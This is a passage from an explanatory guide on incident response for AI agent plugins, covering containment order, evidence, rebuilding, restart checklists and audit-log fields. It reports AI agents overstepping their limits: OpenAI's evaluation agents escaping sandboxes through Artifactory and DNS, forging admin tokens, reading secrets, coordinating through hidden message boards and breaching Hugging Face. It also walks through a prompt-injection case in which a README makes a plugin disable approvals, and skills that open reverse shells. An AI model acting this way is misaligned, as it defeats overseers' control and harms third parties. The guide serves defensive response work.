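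ClawHub's staff can hide a skill and later restore it. Revoking a version is permanent, and according to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, the registry then directs users who ask for the latest version to a remaining one. These measures affect only future installs, because installing a plugin copies its files to the user's machine, and the host normally loads them from there without checking the registry again. Someone who installed a malicious skill on 31 January would still have had it after ClawHub took it down.

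In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive rights to add malicious code to the public repository of the Amazon Q Developer extension, Amazon's AI coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. The build system then included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. Revoking the token first made sense because the attacker could otherwise have put the code back.

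AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' environments. But it warned that the code was still present wherever 1.84.0 was installed. It told customers to stop using that version, including forks and derived copies, and published its hash so that they could identify it. Forks have their own names and distribution, so withdrawing the original would not have affected them. If the code had been valid, containment for customers who already had 1.84.0 would have depended on their reading the bulletin.

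### Changes outside the plugin

Deleting the installed copy of a plugin may not be enough. A plugin that runs inside the host's process, as in OpenClaw, can edit files elsewhere, start other programs and use any account the agent has logged into. Unit 42 says that skills can also act through the agent's authenticated sessions. For example, if a skill adds a forwarding rule to a mailbox, the rule will keep forwarding mail after the skill is deleted.

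Two of the skills that Koi found searched a prediction market as advertised, but a line deep in their code also fetched a command from an attacker's server. When Koi queried the server, it returned a command that opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The command used `nohup`, which keeps a program running after the session that started it has closed. Switching off the skill or quitting OpenClaw would therefore leave the connection open. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes attacks in which other skills change what an agent will do the next time it starts.

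An intruder can leave changes in remote accounts too. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that in 2025 an intruder got into the GitHub account of Salesloft, a sales software company, and added a guest user. A guest user has its own login, so revoking the credential used to add it would not have removed it. Finding every such change takes time, and until someone has checked, it is safest to assume that a plugin with the host's rights may have changed anything the host could reach.

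### The order of steps

On a machine that the operator controls, the following order limits the harm early and loses little evidence:

1. Pause effects. Suspend the run so that the host sends out no more tool calls, but do not close it. If the sandbox is a VM, suspend the whole VM.
2. Capture volatile evidence, meaning whatever disappears when a program ends or a connection closes. This includes the host's memory, the current prompt, the list of running programs and their open connections.
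3. Cut network access for the machine or the VM.
4. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, working from a different machine.
5. Disable the plugin and end the session.
6. Notify the people who can protect other users.

Pausing the run comes first because it limits the harm without destroying anything. The operator should collect evidence before cutting the network because closing a connection can erase the only sign of where data was going. Cutting the network before revoking credentials matters when a hostile program is still running. While online, the program can use a key until the key is revoked, and it may be able to get a replacement through a refresh token or an open browser session. Disabling the plugin changes files and unloads code, so it should wait until someone has copied both. Notifying others comes last because the earlier steps take minutes and the message is more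 useful with evidence attached. If someone else has to carry out an earlier step, the operator should call them immediately.

This order is for cases where the harm comes from the operator's own machine. If an attacker has copied a token and is using it from elsewhere, suspending the agent achieves nothing, and the operator pauses the harm by revoking the token.

### Stopping at once or keeping the evidence

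Suspending a run mostly avoids the conflict between stopping it quickly and learning what happened, because a suspended program does nothing further and its memory stays intact. If the operator cannot suspend the run, whether to kill it depends on whether the harm is still growing and whether the same evidence exists elsewhere. An agent that is deleting files should be killed even if losing its prompt makes the investigation harder, because the files may be unrecoverable.

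Following some published advice destroys evidence without speeding up the response. *OpenClaw Skill Security Audit* (2026), a guide for people who have installed a malicious plugin, tells them to uninstall it, delete its files, work out which keys it may have exposed and replace them, and only then check the logs. They therefore delete the plugin's code, the best evidence of which keys to replace, before they work out which keys were exposed. For example, a skill in Koi's audit called rankaj posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address. Its code contained both the file's name and the address. A user could have copied the folder in seconds before deleting it, and still replaced the keys within a few minutes.

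Stopping immediately does much less harm to an investigation when someone else holds the evidence. An attacker who stole data from Salesforce customers in August 2025 deleted the query jobs he had used, but Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the logs had survived. Salesforce could therefore cut him off without losing the record of what he took.

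### A narrow block or a full stop

That theft involved Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for company websites. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records, and Salesforce could cut that connection much as an agent host can block a plugin. The intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, he used the tokens to copy data from many Salesforce customers, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys.

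On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Both measures were narrow and rested on the view, stated in Salesloft's first notice, that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. The notice also asked administrators to reconnect immediately, while Salesloft was still investigating, so new tokens went into a product whose breach nobody had yet explained. Salesloft did report seeing no sign of continuing malicious activity.

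On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) records that the company disabled Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August and every other Salesloft integration by that evening. Salesforce restored the others on 7 September, after the security firm Mandiant had validated Salesloft's repairs, but kept Drift disconnected. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

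The wider stop disrupted work for Salesloft's customers. Their staff could still make calls and send emails, but the activity no longer reached Salesforce, they could not import records from it, and the forecasting pages stopped working. Data in the two systems also fell out of sync, so Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile it before the connection could resume. Salesloft said there was no evidence of malicious activity in its other integrations, and Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application.

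The other integrations were disrupted for ten days to guard against an attack that investigators never found. This was still reasonable, because on 28 August nobody knew how far the intruder had got, and the first estimate had just proved too small. The narrow block of 20 August was the weaker decision. When the scope is unknown, it is usually better to start with a wide block and reopen connections one at a time as investigators clear them. A narrow block is enough once someone can explain how the attacker got in and what else they could reach the same way.

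Even the full stop required action by both Salesloft and its customers. Salesloft could invalidate the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

### The steps applied to notes-export

This timeline is invented, like the rest of the notes-export example. At 09:00, Ana sees a shell command run without the usual approval request.

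In the first hour, she suspends the host and the command it started, leaving both in memory. She saves the host's memory, the session record and the list of programs and connections to an external disk. She also saves the README, the settings file with its timestamps, and `notes/latest.md`, which she copies as a link. An ordinary copy would save the settings file under the note's name and lose the link, which is the evidence that explains the attack. At 09:25 she disconnects the laptop from the network. From another computer, she revokes the agent's tokens for her code repository and mailbox, and its key for the model.

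In the second hour, Ana ends the suspended session and uses a text editor to remove notes-export from the plugin list. Approval prompts are still turned off in the settings file, so disabling the plugin has not removed what the attacker gained. She therefore leaves the host stopped. At 10:30 she sends her evidence privately to the plugin's maintainer and the host's developer.

During the third to fifth hours, the host's developer reproduces the write on the first attempt, then stops all plugins from writing to the settings file and blocks notes-export 1.3.1. The block disables exports for everyone who has that version. The host in this example fetches the list of blocked versions when it starts, so a session that is already open keeps the plugin until the user restarts.

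In the sixth hour, the maintainer withdraws 1.3.1 from the registry. On a registry with ClawHub's rules, anyone else might not have done so, because ClawHub takes reports of malicious or misleading listings but sends reports about flaws in a plugin's own code to the publisher. If the maintainer had been on holiday, new users could have kept installing notes-export, with the block in the host as their main protection.

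### Software that contains an agent automatically

Ana needed most of an hour for steps that a program could begin in seconds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that detects an incident, contains it and repairs the damage from within the agent's own loop. Developers write its rules in plain language. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, such as the one that runs Python code; a check that describes an incident, such as a sensitive file in an unprotected folder; and a remedy that specifies the response.

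After each use of the named tool, the agent inspects its surroundings to judge whether the check holds. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy with its ordinary tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans before they run.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5. One writes and runs code, one handles household objects in a simulation, and one operates a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing test sets and judged the outcomes by hand. The counts below add up their results for each category of risk, and the times are their averages.

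| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Time to check | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 where possible | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
| Household simulation | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

All 25 incidents that AIR missed with the code agent involved defects in code the agent had written, such as a faulty search pattern. It detected every incident involving files, running programs or network connections, the kinds that matter most for containment. The rules it wrote afterwards also reduced the number of incidents from 54 to 6 and then to none when the researchers ran 100 sampled code tasks three times.

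The code agent's perfect repair rate covers only 7 of the 25 incident categories. Xiao and colleagues marked the other 18, which account for 445 of the 567 incidents, as impossible to repair. AIR could not recover a file the agent had deleted or recall one it had posted online. For these incidents, it could only try to prevent similar ones in future.

The checks also slow down safe tasks. With AIR, the household agent took 44% longer and the browser agent 40% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest putting lightweight filters in front of the checks, or using a smaller model to run them in parallel.

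### Whether software should act without a person

Speed is the main argument for automatic containment, because a person who reads an alert ten minutes late may act only after the damage is done. Drift's stolen tokens worked for twelve days before anyone revoked them. In the AIR study, written remedies worked better than letting the agent improvise. Without them, the repair rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and, counting only detected incidents, from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. The study did not test the code agent for false alarms.

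However, the model that caused the incident also decides whether one has occurred. If text in a README led it to make a harmful call, that text is still in its prompt when it runs the check. None of the experiments included an attacker trying to fool the checks, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the checks would work against one. Xiao and colleagues propose that the agent report its confidence and refer doubtful cases to a person. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but a model influenced by injected text may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

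A bad remedy can also do harm. One of the study's sample rules deletes the copied file and another deletes the phishing email, which would destroy evidence that investigators need. When GPT-5 wrote the rules itself, some required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. If text from a stranger can trigger containment, an attacker can also stop the agent at will, and that may be the attacker's only goal.

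These objections are much weaker against a pause than against a repair. A mistaken pause delays the user but loses no evidence, so software can reasonably impose one without asking. Once the run has stopped, deleting files, restoring settings and blocking a plugin for every user can wait for a person. Wherever the condition allows, ordinary code outside the model should trigger the pause. For irreversible actions, such as posting a file online, that code has to run before the call, because AIR's check comes too late. Ana's host would have needed only a simple rule to hold any plugin's write to the settings file, suspend the run and ask her.

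## Removing the cause and deciding when to restart

A suspended run can continue the attack as soon as someone resumes it. Ana's folder still contains the hostile README, and notes-export 1.3.1 still follows links. Eradication means removing the cause and everything the attack left behind. It is incomplete if the harm would return once Ana lifted containment. Recovery means returning to normal operation, including checking that the restored systems are sound.

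By this test, blocking an attacker's server is containment, because the attacker can rent another. Restoring deleted files from a backup is recovery, and it is wasted effort if the attacker can still delete them.

### What an agent incident can leave behind

An attack can leave something behind in any system the agent could reach.

| Leftover | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | List the accounts on every service the agent could reach and compare them with a list from before the attack | Disable each unexplained account, save its activity record, then delete it |
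| Tokens | List active tokens at the service that issued them, including any issued to anonymous users | Revoke every token issued since the attack began, and any older one the agent could read |
| Signing keys | Check whether the attacker could read the place where the service stores its key | Generate a new key and make the service reject the old one |
| Installed plugins | Compare the files with the hash of the published version; look for programs the plugin started | Stop those programs, delete the plugin and install a corrected release |
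| Changed settings | Compare the settings with a dated backup or a fresh installation | Restore the earlier file |
| Poisoned memory | Read what the agent has saved since the attack began | Restore an earlier copy, or start with an empty memory |
| Cached packages | Compare each cached file with the original publisher's hash | Empty the cache and download the packages again |
| Copies on outside services | Search logs for uploads, and saved evidence for account names and addresses | Save a copy as evidence, ask the service to delete the original, and replace every secret in it |

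Responders replace signing keys before they delete accounts. Many services sign each token with a private key and accept any token with a valid signature. An attacker who has copied that key can make an administrator's token without a password and use it to recreate any deleted account.

Poisoned memory is saved text that carries an attacker's instructions into an agent's later sessions. A malware scanner will usually miss it because it is ordinary prose. Searching for the original wording may miss it too, since the model may have saved a summary in different words.

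Cached packages can undo a recovery. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 break-in by its own agents describes how the agents got a package service to store their container image under a trusted name. A container image is a file from which a machine starts a ready-made program. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute, but anyone who had built a clean server from that cache could have installed the agents' program on it.

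### OpenAI's first clean-up

In June 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another and to send requests to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

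Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The evidence for the June alert and the first clean-up is therefore OpenAI's own account.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research environment was probing other machines for open ports. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and saw that agents were also using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The hostile activity may have looked like the assigned work, since the test itself asked agents to attack software. But the agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before, and two days later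 they were running their own plugins inside it.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found an unauthorised account, plugins that could run commands, and settings that had been changed. That day they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By then OpenAI had removed a credential that many workloads shared, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog.

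Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again through Artifactory, using a separate flaw. The rebuilt service had been running for less than 47 hours. (The timeline in OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the technical report gives the time to the minute.)

The responders dealt well with the compromise they found, keeping the evidence, removing the intruders' access and closing the way in. However, they treated one flaw in Artifactory as the cause, when agents had been using the service to reach the internet since 26 May. The more basic problem was that untrusted agents could send requests to a program with internet access. They still could after the rebuild, so another flaw could let them reach the internet again.

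An internal OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also seen the board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect.

It also survived in a model's weights, which rebuilding a server can't fix. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later attack during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were working. On 8 July its agents started a new board by putting messages in the names of folders. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, which probably made the idea more obvious to them. OpenAI locked down the weights by 23 July, stopped all work on the model and its derivatives on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Other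 developers who train models on their own runs can have the same problem. Ana doesn't, because nobody trained her model on the attack.

### The second clean-up

On 13 July agents used another flaw to copy the rebuilt service's signing key, and forged an administrator token with it. They left the key material and code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the system could read. On 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found these files, decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which gave agents control again without a hidden program or secret account.

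At 12:03 UTC that day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud, taken over the machine running Artifactory and created another administrator account.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards. They shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. They also began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster (the group of machines that ran these services), along with its database and storage. OpenAI cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment.

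OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face by searching outside its own systems. Agents had stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Responders preserved those files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI called to warn Hugging Face, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its investigation.

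### When to rebuild

Cleaning up a system requires a complete list of what the attacker changed, while rebuilding it requires a trustworthy source to build from and a decision about which data to carry over. Rebuilding is safer when the attacker has had administrator rights, because they could have altered the records used to make the list. It is also safer when nobody can tell harmful files from harmless ones.

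Hugging Face had this second difficulty because the agents scattered code from hacking exercises across its servers, and much of it resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder from the operating system. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, draws on a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body. It reports that staff used clean images to rebuild any system they had doubts about, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure.

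According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also closed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, removed their foothold and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to change their access tokens. The summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the mass replacement of credentials and "immutable infrastructure", meaning servers that staff replace from a fixed image and never alter in place. An organisation that works this way can rebuild servers on suspicion alone. If staff have configured the servers by hand over several years, rebuilding a third of them could take weeks, and a careful clean-up may be the only practical choice for the less exposed ones.

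A rebuild also reinstalls any flaw in the software, as OpenAI found on 8 July. It destroys evidence too, unless someone copies the old storage first.

### How long containment took

Time to contain is the time from an alert until the harm stops spreading. In OpenAI's case, the result depends heavily on which alert is counted as the start and which action as the end. OpenAI gives the date of the June alert but not the time of day, so the first two results are in whole days.

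| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | Artifactory taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| First alert, 27 June | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym, 19 July | 22 days |
| Last alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Last alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders delete that day's new administrator account, 20 July, 00:55 UTC | 12 hours 52 minutes |

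Twenty-two days is a fairer figure than eight, which is right only if the work of 5 July ended one incident and another began on 8 July. The agents did use a different flaw the second time, but they were taking the same test and misusing the same service for the same purpose, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two alerts.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the agents' access on 5 July, but the agents got out again within three days. An earlier stop would have helped only if someone had used the time to find out what the message board was for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

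### Pausing after 30 minutes

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards successful actions) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

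The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. Even if notification and assessment had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03. OpenAI's timeline shows the secrets being read an hour and 40 minutes after that.

The rule's effect on 27 June is harder to judge. The alert that day was genuine, and the staff knew what had caused it. If "false positive" can include activity explained by an evaluation, they could have dismissed the alert and let the agents continue. The rule would have stopped the agents only if staff had to decide whether an agent had crossed a boundary. OpenAI's plan to make attempted boundary crossings and unauthorised coordination between agents triggers for escalation would help here.

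OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is the company's assessment of its own system, and it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour, so the same incident is an easy test for them. An alert also doesn't necessarily stop the activity, as the events of 27 June showed.

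A new incident on 20 September gave a better test. An agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which draws on OpenAI's report, monitoring detected the access after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours, so detection had improved more than the response. OpenAI also found that reviewers had sometimes classed escapes as near misses because the agent had not obtained the information it requested, even though its requests had reached outside services.

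### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI's failed restart of 7 July supports four conditions, though not equally.

Whoever decides when to restart has to know the full scope of the incident. At OpenAI, the leaders of the response had not received the May and June observations in a form they could use. The leaders knew how agents had become administrators, but not why agents kept returning to Artifactory. Before a restart, someone should be able to explain every leftover responders found and every route the attacker used, including those that earlier alerts revealed.

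Responders have to replace every key and token the attacker could reach, and search for copies of the old ones. The events of 19 July are strong evidence for this, because agents that had taken no part in the original theft regained control using files left in a cache. Those files would have been useless if OpenAI had replaced the signing key after 13 July, but it could not do so because it had not yet discovered the theft. This condition therefore depends on knowing the scope of the incident.

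The fix has to close the class of flaw as well as the specific flaw the attacker used. The class is best described by what the attacker gained, which in this case was an outside connection through a service that had one. Removing Artifactory closed one such route, but in September an agent found another through DNS. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent that kind of access, and limited DNS requests to a short list of domains.

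Finally, a named person should approve the restart, though the evidence for this is more indirect. OpenAI's account of 7 July states only that the evaluations resumed, and a named approver with the same incomplete information might have approved it too. But someone who has to sign has a reason to ask what the May and June teams saw. OpenAI's new plan includes deciding who may approve restoration after an incident.

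Restarting in stages largely answers the objection that nobody can ever be sure of the full scope, so waiting for certainty would keep systems closed for good. Help Net Security reports that after July OpenAI assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and that a significant number were still waiting in August. That month, OpenAI also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Such delays are expensive, but a mistake does less damage in a small run than in a large one.

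After the September incident, OpenAI added a further check worth copying before it resumed training. It set teams of agents to break out of the research environment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In July, the rebuilt Artifactory had blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but that was a much weaker test than a deliberate attack by capable agents.

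However, OpenAI both ran this test and judged the result. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

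### The restart checklist for notes-export

In the invented example, two days have passed since Ana disconnected her laptop. The host's developer has released version 4.2.1 with the new protection for the settings file, and the maintainer has released notes-export 1.3.2, which resolves links before it checks a path. Ana's saved session record shows that the command she interrupted had already downloaded and started a script. She cannot list everything the script did under her account, so she reinstalls the laptop and restores only her documents from backup.

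Before she starts the agent again, Ana works through this list:

1. **Scope.** She can account for every file that notes-export wrote after she opened the repository, and every command that ran after the settings changed. The script is the one gap, and the reinstallation covers its effects on the laptop.
2. **Leftovers.** The new settings file has approval prompts turned on. The agent's memory comes from a copy made before the attack. The cloned repository is not on the laptop, because its README would start the attack again; a copy stays on the evidence disk.
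3. **Keys.** She has issued new tokens for her code repository and mailbox and a new key for the model, all after the reinstallation. She has also replaced the other passwords and keys that were on the old system. In both accounts she has looked for unfamiliar logins, access keys and forwarding rules.
4. **Flaw class.** She has installed host 4.2.1 and notes-export 1.3.2. The host's developer has confirmed that the protection also covers links that lead to the settings file.
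5. **Trial.** On a disposable virtual machine with no real credentials, she opens the hostile repository and calls the export directly, so that the result does not depend on whether the model follows the README. The plugin refuses to write. With 1.3.1 in its place and the block on that version lifted for the trial, the host refuses instead.
6. **Approval.** Ana approves the restart of her own agent. At the host's developer, one named engineer who did not write the fix decides whether to allow notes-export again, and allows only 1.3.2. The block on 1.3.1 stays.

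## Structured audit logs

The first item on Ana's checklist is to account for every file that notes-export wrote and every command that ran afterwards. For that she needs an audit log, a structured, tamper-resistant record of what people asked of the agent, what it did and under whose authority. Each entry has named fields that a program can search, such as the tool and the path. Nobody who controls the agent or a plugin should be able to alter an entry unnoticed.

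### Records that look like an audit log

Developers keep a debug log to find faults in their own program. They write it mostly as free text, may reword or drop a message in any release, and often let users turn most of it off. Investigators can use it when nothing better exists, but they can infer very little from a missing line.

A chat transcript contains what the user typed and what the model replied. If the model replies that it exported a note, the transcript records that claim but may not record the write itself. Products also shorten transcripts. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio explains that he wanted a screenshot of a fault he had seen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the exchange was no longer in his chat history.

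The reasoning that many models write out before they act is worth keeping as a lead, but it can't establish that a file changed. It is also unreliable evidence of why the model acted, because a README that steers the model towards an export can steer its explanation too. CoSAI recommends collecting traces of tool use as well as logs of prompts.

### The questions and the fields

| Question after an incident | Fields | Best recorder |
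|---|---|---|
| When did it happen, and in which run? | Time, session, run, parent (the step that started this one) | Host |
| Which software acted? | Model, host and plugin versions, with hashes of the host and plugin files | Host |
| What entered the context, and from where? | Source of each input, hash of its text | Host |
| Which tool ran, with which arguments? | Tool name, arguments, result | Host |
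| Which rule allowed it? | Policy decision, the rule, the settings in force | Host |
| Who approved it? | Name, time, the text the prompt displayed | Host |
| Whose credentials did it use? | Identifier of the account or token, never the token itself | Host, and the service that accepted it |
| What changed? | Files touched, with hashes before and after; machines contacted | Operating system, network proxy, remote service |

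A version number doesn't reliably identify a plugin, because a tampered copy can have the same one. For approvals, the log needs to include the text the person saw, because someone who allowed an export to `notes/latest.md` did not agree to a change of settings. A credential field would have helped with the Docker proxy flaw, where the policy log didn't show that a request contained a user's key.

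The host should record what changed rather than rely on the plugin's report. Notes-export would report the path it received, `notes/latest.md`, even though the text was written elsewhere. The host should also write one entry before a risky call starts and another when it ends, because otherwise a call that crashes the host would leave no record.

It also helps if the log distinguishes the agent from the person it acts for. When Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft's log records a Copilot interaction rather than a file opened by that user. Korman thinks this is correct.

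### Three entries for notes-export

These entries are invented, like the rest of the example. The hashes are shortened, the times have no date, and the second and third entries leave out the host and model versions, which match the first entry's. Entry 40, not shown, contains Ana's request to set up the project.

```json
{
  "seq": 41, "time": "08:58:12", "prev": "71ac…",
  "session": "s-118", "run": "r-3", "parent": "turn-1",
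  "host": "4.2.0, sha256 d20f…", "model": "example-model-2",
  "event": "input",
  "source": {"kind": "file", "path": "/home/ana/demo/README.md",
             "author": "outside"},
  "content": "sha256 3c58…"
}
{
  "seq": 42, "time": "08:58:31", "prev": "c41e…",
  "session": "s-118", "run": "r-3", "parent": "turn-1",
  "event": "tool_call",
  "tool": "notes-export", "version": "1.3.1, sha256 a6b3…",
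  "arguments": {"path": "notes/latest.md", "text": "sha256 9b1e…"},
  "policy": {"decision": "allow", "rule": "exports-in-workspace",
             "settings": "sha256 e77a…"},
  "approval": "not required",
  "credential": "os-user:ana",
  "result": "ok",
  "changed": [{"path": "/home/ana/.agent/settings.json",
               "before": "sha256 e77a…", "after": "sha256 9b1e…"}]
}
{
  "seq": 43, "time": "09:00:04", "prev": "08bf…",
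  "session": "s-118", "run": "r-3", "parent": "turn-1",
  "event": "tool_call",
  "tool": "shell",
  "arguments": {"command": "make setup"},
  "policy": {"decision": "allow", "rule": "approval-prompts-off",
             "settings": "sha256 9b1e…"},
  "approval": "none",
  "credential": "os-user:ana",
  "result": "started"
}
```

An investigator would start with the symptom and work backwards. Entry 43 shows that `make setup` ran without approval because prompts were off under a settings file whose hash begins with 9b1e. Entry 42 shows that the file's hash changed from e77a to 9b1e during a call to notes-export. The text passed to the plugin has the same hash as the new file, so the plugin replaced the settings with exactly that text. The call requested a path inside the workspace, but the changed file is outside it, which is the sandbox escape. Entry 41 shows that a stranger's README had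 entered the context 19 seconds earlier. The README's stored text contains both the instruction to export and the settings to write.

A host can record what was in the context, but not which part the model acted on, so a reader of the log can only infer that the README caused the call. The inference is safe here because the text matches the README exactly and Ana hadn't asked for an export. It would be weaker if the model had reworded the text.

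If entry 41 had no `source` field, the investigator would still have the hostile text and the change it led to, but couldn't tell whether the agent read that text in a stranger's file or Ana pasted it into the chat. That would leave the first triage question, who controlled the input, unanswered. If Ana supplied the text, she changed her own settings, and a developer with rules like OpenClaw's could close the report. Her saved copy of the README would answer the question, since its hash would match. If the text had come from a web page that has since changed, the question might never be answered.

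### OpenTelemetry and OCSF

Hosts, plugins and remote services each keep their own records, which are easier to combine if they share field names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines such names for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that contained it. Linked spans form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span for each tool execution that records the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and the kind of error if the call failed. Arguments and results are optional, with a warning that they may be sensitive. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and the model that answered. OpenTelemetry also defines fields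 for the MCP method, protocol version, session and resource. MCP messages can carry the identifiers that link spans, so a trace can continue from the host into a plugin, as in the library documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026). Some hosts already use these conventions. The monitoring company Honeycomb notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets many of the fields itself.

The span for a tool call has no field for the plugin's version, the approval, the policy rule, the credential or the files changed. With the default settings, entry 42 would record only that a tool called notes-export ran at 08:58:31 without an error. That is enough to measure speed and failures. A host developer can add the missing fields under custom names, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

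The names are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where their status is "Development", and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names unless the user opts into the new ones. Two hosts can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same thing, so an operator should note which version each host uses.

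The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events, meant for the tools that security teams use to search and correlate logs. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, which added a profile for AI operations. A profile is a set of extra fields for existing event types. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a third-party rendering of the schema, lists only two fields, one for the model and one for the message context, such as the protocol, role and session. They can be attached to events for API calls, data store access and program activity.

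Neither field records an approval or the origin of an input. In OCSF, as lmodel shows, an "agent" is a monitoring program such as an endpoint sensor, so a search for agents may return security products and no AI agents. The software-security foundation OWASP is working on part of the gap. Its *AOS tracing with OCSF* adds an activity named "Agent Tool Use" to the event for API calls.

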